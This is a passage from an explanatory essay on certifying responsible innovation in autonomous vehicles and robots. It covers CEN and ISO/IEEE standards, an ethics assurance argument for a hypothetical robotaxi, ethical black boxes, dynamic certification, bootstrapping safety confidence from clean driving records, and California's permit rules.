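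An auditor would have trouble enforcing even the choice of assessment size, which determines whether a part-time assistant or a senior staff member leads the work. A small assessment is for one or two significant issues, at least one scored 2. A medium one is for three or four issues, at least one scored 3 or 4, and a large one is for five or more, at least one scored 4 or 5. A shuttle project with only two issues, safety scored 5 and privacy scored 3, fits none of these descriptions.

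The final stage of CWA 17145, review and audit, is the closest to certification. An assessor and the team sign a contract that sets out the criteria, and the assessor later reports whether the team has met the agreed milestones. In a publicly funded project, the assessor's opinion on whether the assessment should continue may be binding. But the milestones can be reports, publications or meetings with the people affected, so the shuttle team could meet them by consulting disabled passengers twice and filing the minutes, without altering the ramp. CEN also recommends keeping the review of the assessment plan confidential, so residents might never learn that a reviewer had asked for changes.

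The other agreement, CWA 17796, helps companies plan responsible innovation over several years. KIT's *New CEN Standard* lists its six steps: securing commitment from top management, analysing the company's situation, choosing the most important issues, trying out actions with the people affected, measuring the results and drawing up a long-term plan. CEN's *Responsibility-by-design* (2021) presents these as guidelines consistent with ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard. A company could therefore add them to a system that auditors already examine. It would still choose its own indicators, so it could count workshops, which is easier than counting the wheelchair users who can board.

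ISO 39003 is specifically about ethics in the safety of autonomous vehicles, but it applies only to level 5, where a car can drive itself in any conditions. The shuttle keeps to a fixed route, so it is level 4, like today's robotaxis, and the standard doesn't cover it. According to BSI (2023), the British standards body, a manufacturer could choose to self-certify against the guidelines in ISO 39003, but the standard gives no guidance on which outcomes are desirable.

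Lisa Dorn of Cranfield University, who joined the committee that wrote the standard, describes its aims in *Case Study 3*. A manufacturer can formally declare that it complies, which is meant to assure buyers and society that it has addressed the ethical issues. But a cyclist couldn't learn from the declaration whether the manufacturer had decided to put passengers' safety ahead of cyclists'.

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, encourages designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deceiving people or making them too dependent on a machine, just as they look for physical ones. Compliance with IEEE 7001, a standard from an engineers' association, is easier to check because it defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. An assessor can determine which level a system reaches, though someone still has to decide which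 level is enough.

IEEE CertifAIEd goes further by offering a certification mark. Assessors examine a system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These criteria matter to RRI, but an autonomous shuttle could meet all four even if nobody had asked local residents whether they wanted it.

| Proposal | Requirements to check | Agreed evidence | Independent assessor | Consequence of failing |
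|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA 17145 | Few, mostly recommendations | Documents and milestones agreed at the start | Recommended | Sometimes a binding opinion on whether the assessment continues |
| CWA 17796 | None, guidelines only | Indicators the company chooses | Not among the six steps | None |
| ISO 39003 | None, guidelines for level 5 only | The maker's own method | Not needed for self-certification | None |
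| BS 8611 | None, guidelines only | Left to the designer | Not needed | None |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency | Depends on the level claimed | Possible | None unless a law or contract adds one |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Criteria on four topics | Material the assessor examines | Yes | No certification mark |

None of these would by itself keep a shuttle off the road.

### An ethics case for a robotaxi

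*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) applies the structure of a safety case to ethics. The argument has to support the claim that using a system for a particular purpose in a particular place is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as nobody affected being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. For example, a taxi driver's objection may be unreasonable if the driver wants to ban all competition, but it is much stronger if the driver would lose a livelihood and receive nothing in return.

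Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary robotaxi service between a city's main station and places within an area five miles wide. The company first identifies who benefits, how likely and important each benefit is, and how it will check that the benefits last. Because a hypothetical benefit cannot justify a real risk, the company needs evidence of the benefits.

Next, the company does the same for harms. These include crashes, but also anxiety, invasion of privacy, environmental damage, lost income and a pedestrian detector that works less well for some groups. The company has to show that it is managing each risk for each group.

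Autonomy, here meaning people's control over their own lives, comes next. A woman travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, so the company should find out what passengers want it to consider. Passengers can agree to use the service, but asking every pedestrian for consent is impractical. Porter and colleagues think trustworthy regulators could consent on pedestrians' behalf. People nearby should also be able to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions.

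The company records the results for every group. A much simplified version might look like this.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, perhaps cheaper travel | Crashes, cameras in the car | Little control during the ride |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, if the taxis drive well | Crashes, cameras on the street | Cannot opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of income | No say in the change |
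| Operator | Revenue | Financial and legal losses | None |

The last part of the argument concerns justice across the whole table. No group should bear only risk, and anyone who bears risk for little benefit should receive more benefit or some compensation. The taxi drivers' row fails this test, so the company would have to offer them something like retraining. If it could not correct such a problem, Porter and colleagues would regard the service as unacceptable.

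The company must then check that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for example by excluding disabled passengers or making affordable transport harder for poorer residents to reach. Finally, specialists and the affected groups negotiate. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. This procedure adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. In the example, the city council might agree to publish air-quality measurements and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed standard.

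This method could reject a fleet that passes a test based on total deaths. In the earlier example, fleet B reduced deaths from 100 to 48 but raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 43. Pedestrians would bear more risk, so unless they gained something else from the service, the company would have to change the cars, the streets or the terms of the service.

Certifying the whole argument would be difficult because two honest assessors could disagree about whether an objection is reasonable. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure the importance of a benefit, when a limit on autonomy becomes undue, and how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable. They also warn against treating the pattern as a checklist.

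The negotiated promises are much easier to certify. An auditor can check whether the drivers were retrained and whether the council published the measurements. The auditor can also check who took part in the negotiation, which matters because Porter and colleagues worry that rich and powerful parties could dominate it. The people affected would still have to judge whether the promises are sufficient. The robotaxi service is hypothetical, so it is unclear how often real companies and residents would agree.

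### Benchmarks and the ethical black box

Benchmarks could show whether RRI has improved the shuttle itself. Winfield and Studley describe a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing systems, and regard it as an informal standard. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tests mobile robots on ramps, stairs and other obstacles made of wood, so other laboratories can reproduce the tests cheaply. Some robot competitions score both complete tasks and individual functions.

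A shuttle benchmark could likewise test both a complete task and single functions. The complete task might be to take a wheelchair user from the station to the hospital entrance without help, while a single-function test might measure how reliably the ramp meets the kerb. A certificate could then require that 19 out of 20 participants complete the journey. This result would show whether consulting wheelchair users had produced a shuttle they can use, which the minutes of a meeting would not.

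In Winfield and Studley's account, ethics underpins standards, and standards underpin regulation. Certification gives the public confidence that a system is safe. But these links don't help where no authority is responsible for a system. A personal care robot in a British care home arguably comes under the workplace safety regulator. The same robot in a private house has no regulator, and no agency has the job of investigating if it injures someone.

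In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, to help with such investigations. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, movements and control decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that if a robot reasons explicitly about ethics, the recorder should also store the steps of that reasoning. The recorder would need its own standard and certification.

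The Tempe crash shows why internal records matter. Video alone would show that Uber's car failed to brake, but not that its software kept reclassifying the woman and discarding her previous positions. Records of a neural network are less informative, because an investigator could have every number the network calculated and still not know why it misclassified a person.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested the investigation process in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* by staging an accident involving a volunteer wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their statements alongside the black box's data to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A staged accident is a good way to practise these steps, but it can't reproduce the pressure on a company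 with a business to protect, such as Cruise after its crash in San Francisco.

Recorders are among the easier parts of responsible innovation to certify, since an inspector can check that one is present and works. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that standards require robots to record the minutes before an accident, but acknowledges the tension between accountability and privacy. The hospital shuttle's recorder, for example, might reveal who was going for treatment, so the team would have to decide how long to keep the data and who could see it.

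### From recommendations to design decisions

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), an expert group advising the European Commission applies responsible research and innovation (RRI) to driverless transport. The group argues that technical progress alone will not deliver safer roads and better access to transport, and makes 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers.

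Some of these recommendations could become requirements that an auditor can check. For example, the group wants an objective baseline for comparing safety, step-by-step testing that doesn't endanger other road users, tools for auditing algorithms, and a shared map of who has which obligations. It also suggests that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. An auditor could test this if someone collected data on how much people walk and cycle near the cars. The recommendation to promote a "culture of responsibility" would be much harder to audit.

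Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, brought engineers and philosophers together in Milan to turn the recommendations into design tools, such as flowcharts, for individual functions of a car. They found the principle of personal autonomy ambiguous, because full automation gives passengers time to do as they like but takes away their control over the car. The shuttle team therefore can't determine from a requirement to "respect autonomy" whether passengers should be able to override the shuttle's speed.

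Fossa and colleagues acknowledge that examining one function at a time can miss problems that arise when functions interact. They intend the tools to support discussion and write that "Ethics cannot be substituted by checklists or flowcharts."

Certifiers also face difficulties, which Anand (2024) studied in *What are the barriers to responsibly certifying ADS on Dutch roads?*, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis written with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. Anand interviewed 21 people, including regulators, developers, academics and consultants, using questions based on the four dimensions of RRI. Five people then helped rank the obstacles by severity and complexity.

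Prominent obstacles included the difficulty of involving the public, building up the authority's own expertise and defining "safe enough". Others were regulation that lagged behind technology, poor coordination between authorities, and "open norms" (rules that state an aim but not how to meet it). Anand also describes trade-offs between safety, sustainability and legal rigour.

The interviews show what informed people found difficult, not how often these difficulties led to bad decisions. But they fit the carmakers' complaint that authorities lack the capacity to assess safety cases under the UN regulation. An authority that is still learning to judge safety arguments would probably find it even harder to judge whether a company had listened to the public. Anand recommends that the authority invest in its own skills and make inclusive practices mandatory, which would apply RRI to the certifier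 as well as the manufacturer.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics can object that certifying a process rewards paperwork. The shuttle team could hold its workshops, hire an ethicist, file every form and receive a certificate, then launch a shuttle that wheelchair users can't board. The certificate might even make matters worse by giving the company an easy answer to complaints. Reflexivity seems especially vulnerable, because a team that knows the audit criteria can write a thoughtful account of its motives without questioning them. EPSRC takes a similar view of checklists. Its *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* states that there is no prescriptive, overarching checklist for RRI.

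Quality managers have long faced the same criticism. A familiar example is that a company could be certified to ISO 9001 for making concrete lifejackets, provided that it made them all the same way. Quality managers reply that a proper quality system includes results. ISO 9001 requires a company to set measurable objectives, monitor customer satisfaction, investigate failures and correct their causes, so an auditor should ask how the company responded to complaints about its lifejackets.

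Safety managers can add that waiting for outcomes is sometimes unacceptable, since an audit could have found Uber's lack of a safety plan before anyone was hurt. They also combine audits with tests and monitoring after launch, as the UN regulation does.

This is a good reply if RRI auditors trace people's concerns through to the product. Suppose passengers and residents raise 60 concerns about the shuttle. The auditor picks 15 at random and checks what the team decided about each one, why, what it changed and whether the change worked. If the team had ignored 15 of the 60, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one ignored concern. The team could reject a concern, but it would have to give a reason.

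A company could still game this audit by repainting the seats without changing the ramp. The audit therefore needs to be combined with outcome tests such as the boarding benchmark, and both should be repeated when the service changes.

RRI is generally harder to audit than quality management because it must also account for people who can't use the product. A customer can return a faulty lifejacket, but a wheelchair user who can't board the shuttle never appears in its passenger survey. The company could therefore report excellent satisfaction, and the auditor would have to look for the excluded people elsewhere, for example among hospital patients who still travel by taxi. An auditor also can't determine which outcome is socially desirable if residents disagree about whether the shuttle should replace the bus.

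### Has certification changed a product?

There appears to be no published evidence that a certified RRI process has changed a product. One reason is that most of the proposals don't lead to a certificate, so there is little to study.

The closest evidence concerns RRI without certification. CEN based its responsibility-by-design guidelines on eight industrial pilot projects, which tried to use RRI to improve the social value and performance of companies' products. The companies drew up plans for responsible innovation, but these plans do not prove that RRI changed the finished products or made them better. In the guidelines, CEN described efforts to put RRI into practice in industry as still limited.

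There is also little evidence about research teams. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study, notes that few empirical studies have examined whether training in responsible innovation changes how people design things. The study surveyed and interviewed EPSRC-funded researchers and doctoral students about the influence of the AREA framework. Their answers can show whether they think their work changed, but people who have just been trained may overestimate the effect.

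A funder could run a stronger test by randomly assigning half of 40 robotics projects to an audited RRI process and giving the others the same amount of money for ordinary user research. Every team would record its design at the start, and reviewers who did not know which teams had been audited would look for substantial changes at the end. With 20 teams in each group, only a large difference, such as substantial changes by 14 audited teams and six of the others, would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The reviewers would also have to test whether the changes helped anyone, since audited teams might make changes mainly to satisfy the auditor.

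## Dynamic certification: permission that widens as evidence grows

Regulators ordinarily certify a system once, usually after engineers have finished the design and before the machine has spent long among the public. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes certifying pairs of uses and contexts, such as delivering parcels by air in a suburb. The regulator permits a few pairs at first, then adds, narrows or withdraws them as evidence arrives. The proposal follows the precedent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves some drugs for limited uses under close supervision and broadens the approval as further studies support it.

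The evidence comes from three stages of testing. Early-phase testing uses models and laboratories, sometimes before any hardware exists. Transitional testing puts the machine in controlled surroundings, such as an industrial park with little traffic, where engineers look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the machine works among the public under close monitoring, but only within the permitted pairs. The machine can return to an earlier stage if testing reveals something unexpected.

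### A drone that lands where it loses its signal

In the paper's example, a drone delivers parcels while a wheeled robot makes deliveries on the ground below. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it lands on the spot, which causes an accident if the robot is there.

In the first round, engineers divide the area into a grid and model the drone as losing its connection with probability p₁ and regaining it with probability p₂. They don't control the robot, so the drone has to cope with its random movements. Software then finds the flight plan with the best chance of reaching the destination without landing on the robot. The engineers know little about the signal, so they assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal. On that assumption, the drone completes its mission safely at least 93% of the time.

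Suppose later tests show that the two probabilities differ. The engineers would use the model to recalculate the chance of success for each combination, and might set a limit of 0.15 on p₁. A suburb could meet this limit while a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, does not. The regulator would then permit deliveries only in the suburb.

The drone could qualify for the city if the company fitted a better radio or the city added signal towers. It could also land only on rooftops, which the robot cannot reach. In the model, it then succeeds whatever p₁ and p₂ are, but it may wait a long time on a roof for the robot to leave the destination. The engineers therefore add battery charge to the model and start another round.

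The limit on p₁ is useful because someone can measure the signal in a new suburb before the drone flies there. But the model includes only one kind of accident, so landing on a child does not count as a failure unless someone adds children to the model.

Engineers contribute the model, a description of the surroundings and the tests. Regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and which pairs to permit. The people affected help to define success, which can't be derived mathematically. Bakirtzis and colleagues point out that in many apparent failures, the machine works as designed, but its users don't share the definition of success it was designed to meet. Such disagreements often appear only when untrained people start using the machine.

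Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, extend the method to embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine, and add legal and ethical requirements to the tests. A city delivery robot, for example, should arrive on time but must not speed through crowds, and designers can use a model to find that conflict before anyone builds the robot. They need engineering to make it avoid lamp posts, and also knowledge of human behaviour to make it hand parcels to people. Monitoring can then show whether the robot treats different groups fairly. If it gave way less reliably to wheelchair users, the regulator could restrict it to streets where they have more room.

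Dynamic certification is demanding for regulators, who must be able to recognise good behaviour and enforce it. The 2024 paper acknowledges that little research exists on how engineers, social scientists and ethicists should work together on such projects. It also warns that without better predictive models, dynamic certification could become another checklist for "deploy and monitor", which it calls "a recipe for repeated failures".

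### Growing a fleet from one car

Neither paper gives a formula for how far a clean record should widen permission, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) do in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They consider the claim that a fleet will complete a limited amount of further driving without a mishap, which is much easier to support than a claim about its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) made a similar argument about aircraft. A thousand test flights cannot support a prediction about hundreds of millions of flights, but they may be enough to justify a small fleet's first six months, and experience from those months then helps to justify the next six.

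The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only P, the probability that the car has no fault that would ever cause a mishap. After a clean period, the chance of a further clean period k times as long is at least the smallest value of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, is the chance that a faulty car would have got through the first period.

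Suppose P is 80% and the company wants a 90% chance of no mishap. Then k is 3, so each clean period justifies further driving three times as long. The least favourable case is a faulty car that had a 61% chance of surviving the first period and has a 22% chance of surviving the next. This is the least favourable case because a much worse car would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive both periods. The clean record lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 20% to 13%. If it is faulty, it has a 78% chance of a mishap in the next period, so the overall risk is 78% of 13%, or about 10%, which is the risk the company accepts.

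Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. One car driving for one month completes one vehicle-month.

| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None from driving, only from earlier evidence |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the 39 vehicle-months last 4.3 months. The permitted period grows as clean driving accumulates.

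In this model, a faultless car never has a mishap, so the chance of a mishap over the whole schedule cannot exceed 20%, the assessor's initial doubt that the car is faultless, however many 10% risks the schedule includes. That is still a large risk if "mishap" means a serious injury, though an assessor could also count near misses. For a 99% chance of no mishap with the same tripling, the assessor must be 98% confident that the car is faultless before the first one sets off.

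No complex car is free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues treat a serious accident rate of at most one per 100 million km as close enough to zero for a short trial. At that rate, the chance of a serious accident is only 1% over 100 vehicle-months, or a million km. As the distance grows, the approximation gets steadily worse and the company needs stronger evidence of other kinds.

A growing fleet also uses up its permitted driving faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so four times the driving takes only twice as long. With k at 3, a clean year therefore supports just one more year. In another example, a company runs five vehicles on restricted sites such as mines for two years, then adds ten a month. The period covered drops to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

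### After an accident or a software update

A single accident ends the schedule, because it proves that the car was not faultless. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. A car that has one serious accident per 100 million km has only a 0.1% chance of one in its first 100,000 km, so an accident then is a strong warning. But a fleet of equally good cars has a 10% chance of an accident by 10 million km and a 50% chance by 70 million km. The method has no rule for continuing after that first accident.

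Under dynamic certification, a regulator could withdraw permission for only the affected pair, such as passenger trips at night in rain. This works if investigators know that the fault is confined to those conditions. The Cruise car's fault was in what it did after a collision, and that collision could have happened on many kinds of street.

A software update can also reset the schedule. If driving before the update no longer counts, an update after month 3 erases all 13 vehicle-months and returns the company to one car. A company that updated its software every month would never get beyond one car. Resetting the count would also give companies a reason to delay repairing known faults, so a regulator would need to treat urgent repairs differently.

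As with ordinary test mileage, the old record can still count if the company shows that the change did no harm. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests testing only what changed and running regression tests to check that the earlier guarantees still hold. This works well for the drone's new radio, which mainly changes how often the drone loses the signal, but less well for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

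Old evidence can also count in part after operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence. The method does not yet cover a change of season and software together.

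### Checking a certificate on the road

In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) reviewed 14 standards and related documents for automated driving and found that only seven provided for updates to a certified system without repeating the whole certification. They argue that a certificate can lose its value over time, so vehicles should be able to check its validity while they drive.

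If a car starts behaving strangely, nearby cars could check its certificate and find that the car lacks a critical security update or was never certified for this situation. A certificate might be good enough for some joint tasks, such as exchanging weather data, but not for others, such as driving in a platoon, a line of vehicles that travel very close together to save fuel.

Kusnirakova and Buhnova also suggest rating a certificate's validity on a scale instead of treating it as simply valid or invalid. The rating might reflect the time since the last official check. Reports from other vehicles could lower a car's reputation and, in serious cases, lead to the suspension of its certificate. They also want certification to cover ethical behaviour, which most of the standards they reviewed neglected.

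Checking the software version and current permissions seems the most practical part, because it would let a regulator's decision take effect across a fleet immediately. Reputation scores are riskier, because hacked cars could file false reports about safe ones. An intermediate score would also need a definite consequence, such as a lower speed limit. No check can reveal a fault that nobody has noticed, so the Cruise car could have passed one just before it drove off with a woman underneath.

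### Who carries the risk of the trial

Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, pedestrians near a test car cannot refuse to take part. Bootstrapping limits the chance of a mishap but doesn't establish who may choose the limit. People in the first neighbourhood also face the greatest uncertainty, while much of the benefit may go to people who get the service later.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that analysis, simulation and testing together can remove enough uncertainty before launch. Repeating a full road trial for every update would probably cost too much. They propose that a company start with a reasonable, evidence-based expectation that its cars will meet their safety target, then use operating data to strengthen it. This is a good argument for a small launch over a large one, but it doesn't show that the people on the street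 have accepted the risk. Arguably, an elected local authority should therefore have to agree first, and the company should compensate anyone its cars injure without making them prove negligence.

Another objection is political. Once people rely on robotaxis to get to work, a regulator who restricts them will face angry passengers and a company that has paid for the fleet. California has nevertheless suspended Cruise's driverless permits and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but both decisions followed conspicuous incidents. The state might not have acted as firmly in response to a slow rise in near misses.

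Permits that expire would make it easier for a regulator to limit a service, because the company would have to justify continuing and the regulator would not have to revoke anything. The nine cars in the schedule could have a permit for 4.3 months, renewable only if the company submits a clean record. Officials could still renew permits out of habit when the evidence is weak, so they should publish the conditions for renewal before the service becomes popular.

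### What permit schemes already contain

California has many of the elements of dynamic certification. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a progression from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then commercial service. Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase and submit a safety case. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it drives.

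Permission can also widen. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation or different days of operation, require a modified permit and can trigger more testing. The rules also give local officials a simple form of run-time control. During an emergency, they can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

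Other American schemes are newer. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia alongside California as places that require a permit. Texas introduced its requirement only in September 2025. Some schemes set conditions for renewal or require a separate permit for each phase. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government limit where a car may drive itself, and reports required by the UN regulation could supply evidence for changing such limits.

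These schemes generally have no rule for how much further driving a given amount of evidence permits. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study covering several companies, found that they use both measurements and engineering judgement to decide whether to expand, restrict or redesign a system, with no universal threshold. California requires that deployment pose no "unreasonable risk" but does not define the term, as Covington notes.

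The state's mileage requirement does not fill this gap, because 50,000 clean miles provide little evidence of safety. Under the bootstrapping rule with k = 3, the combined 100,000 miles from both phases would justify 300,000 more, even if every test mile counted in full. Waymo's fleet would drive that far in about half a day at its early 2026 pace.
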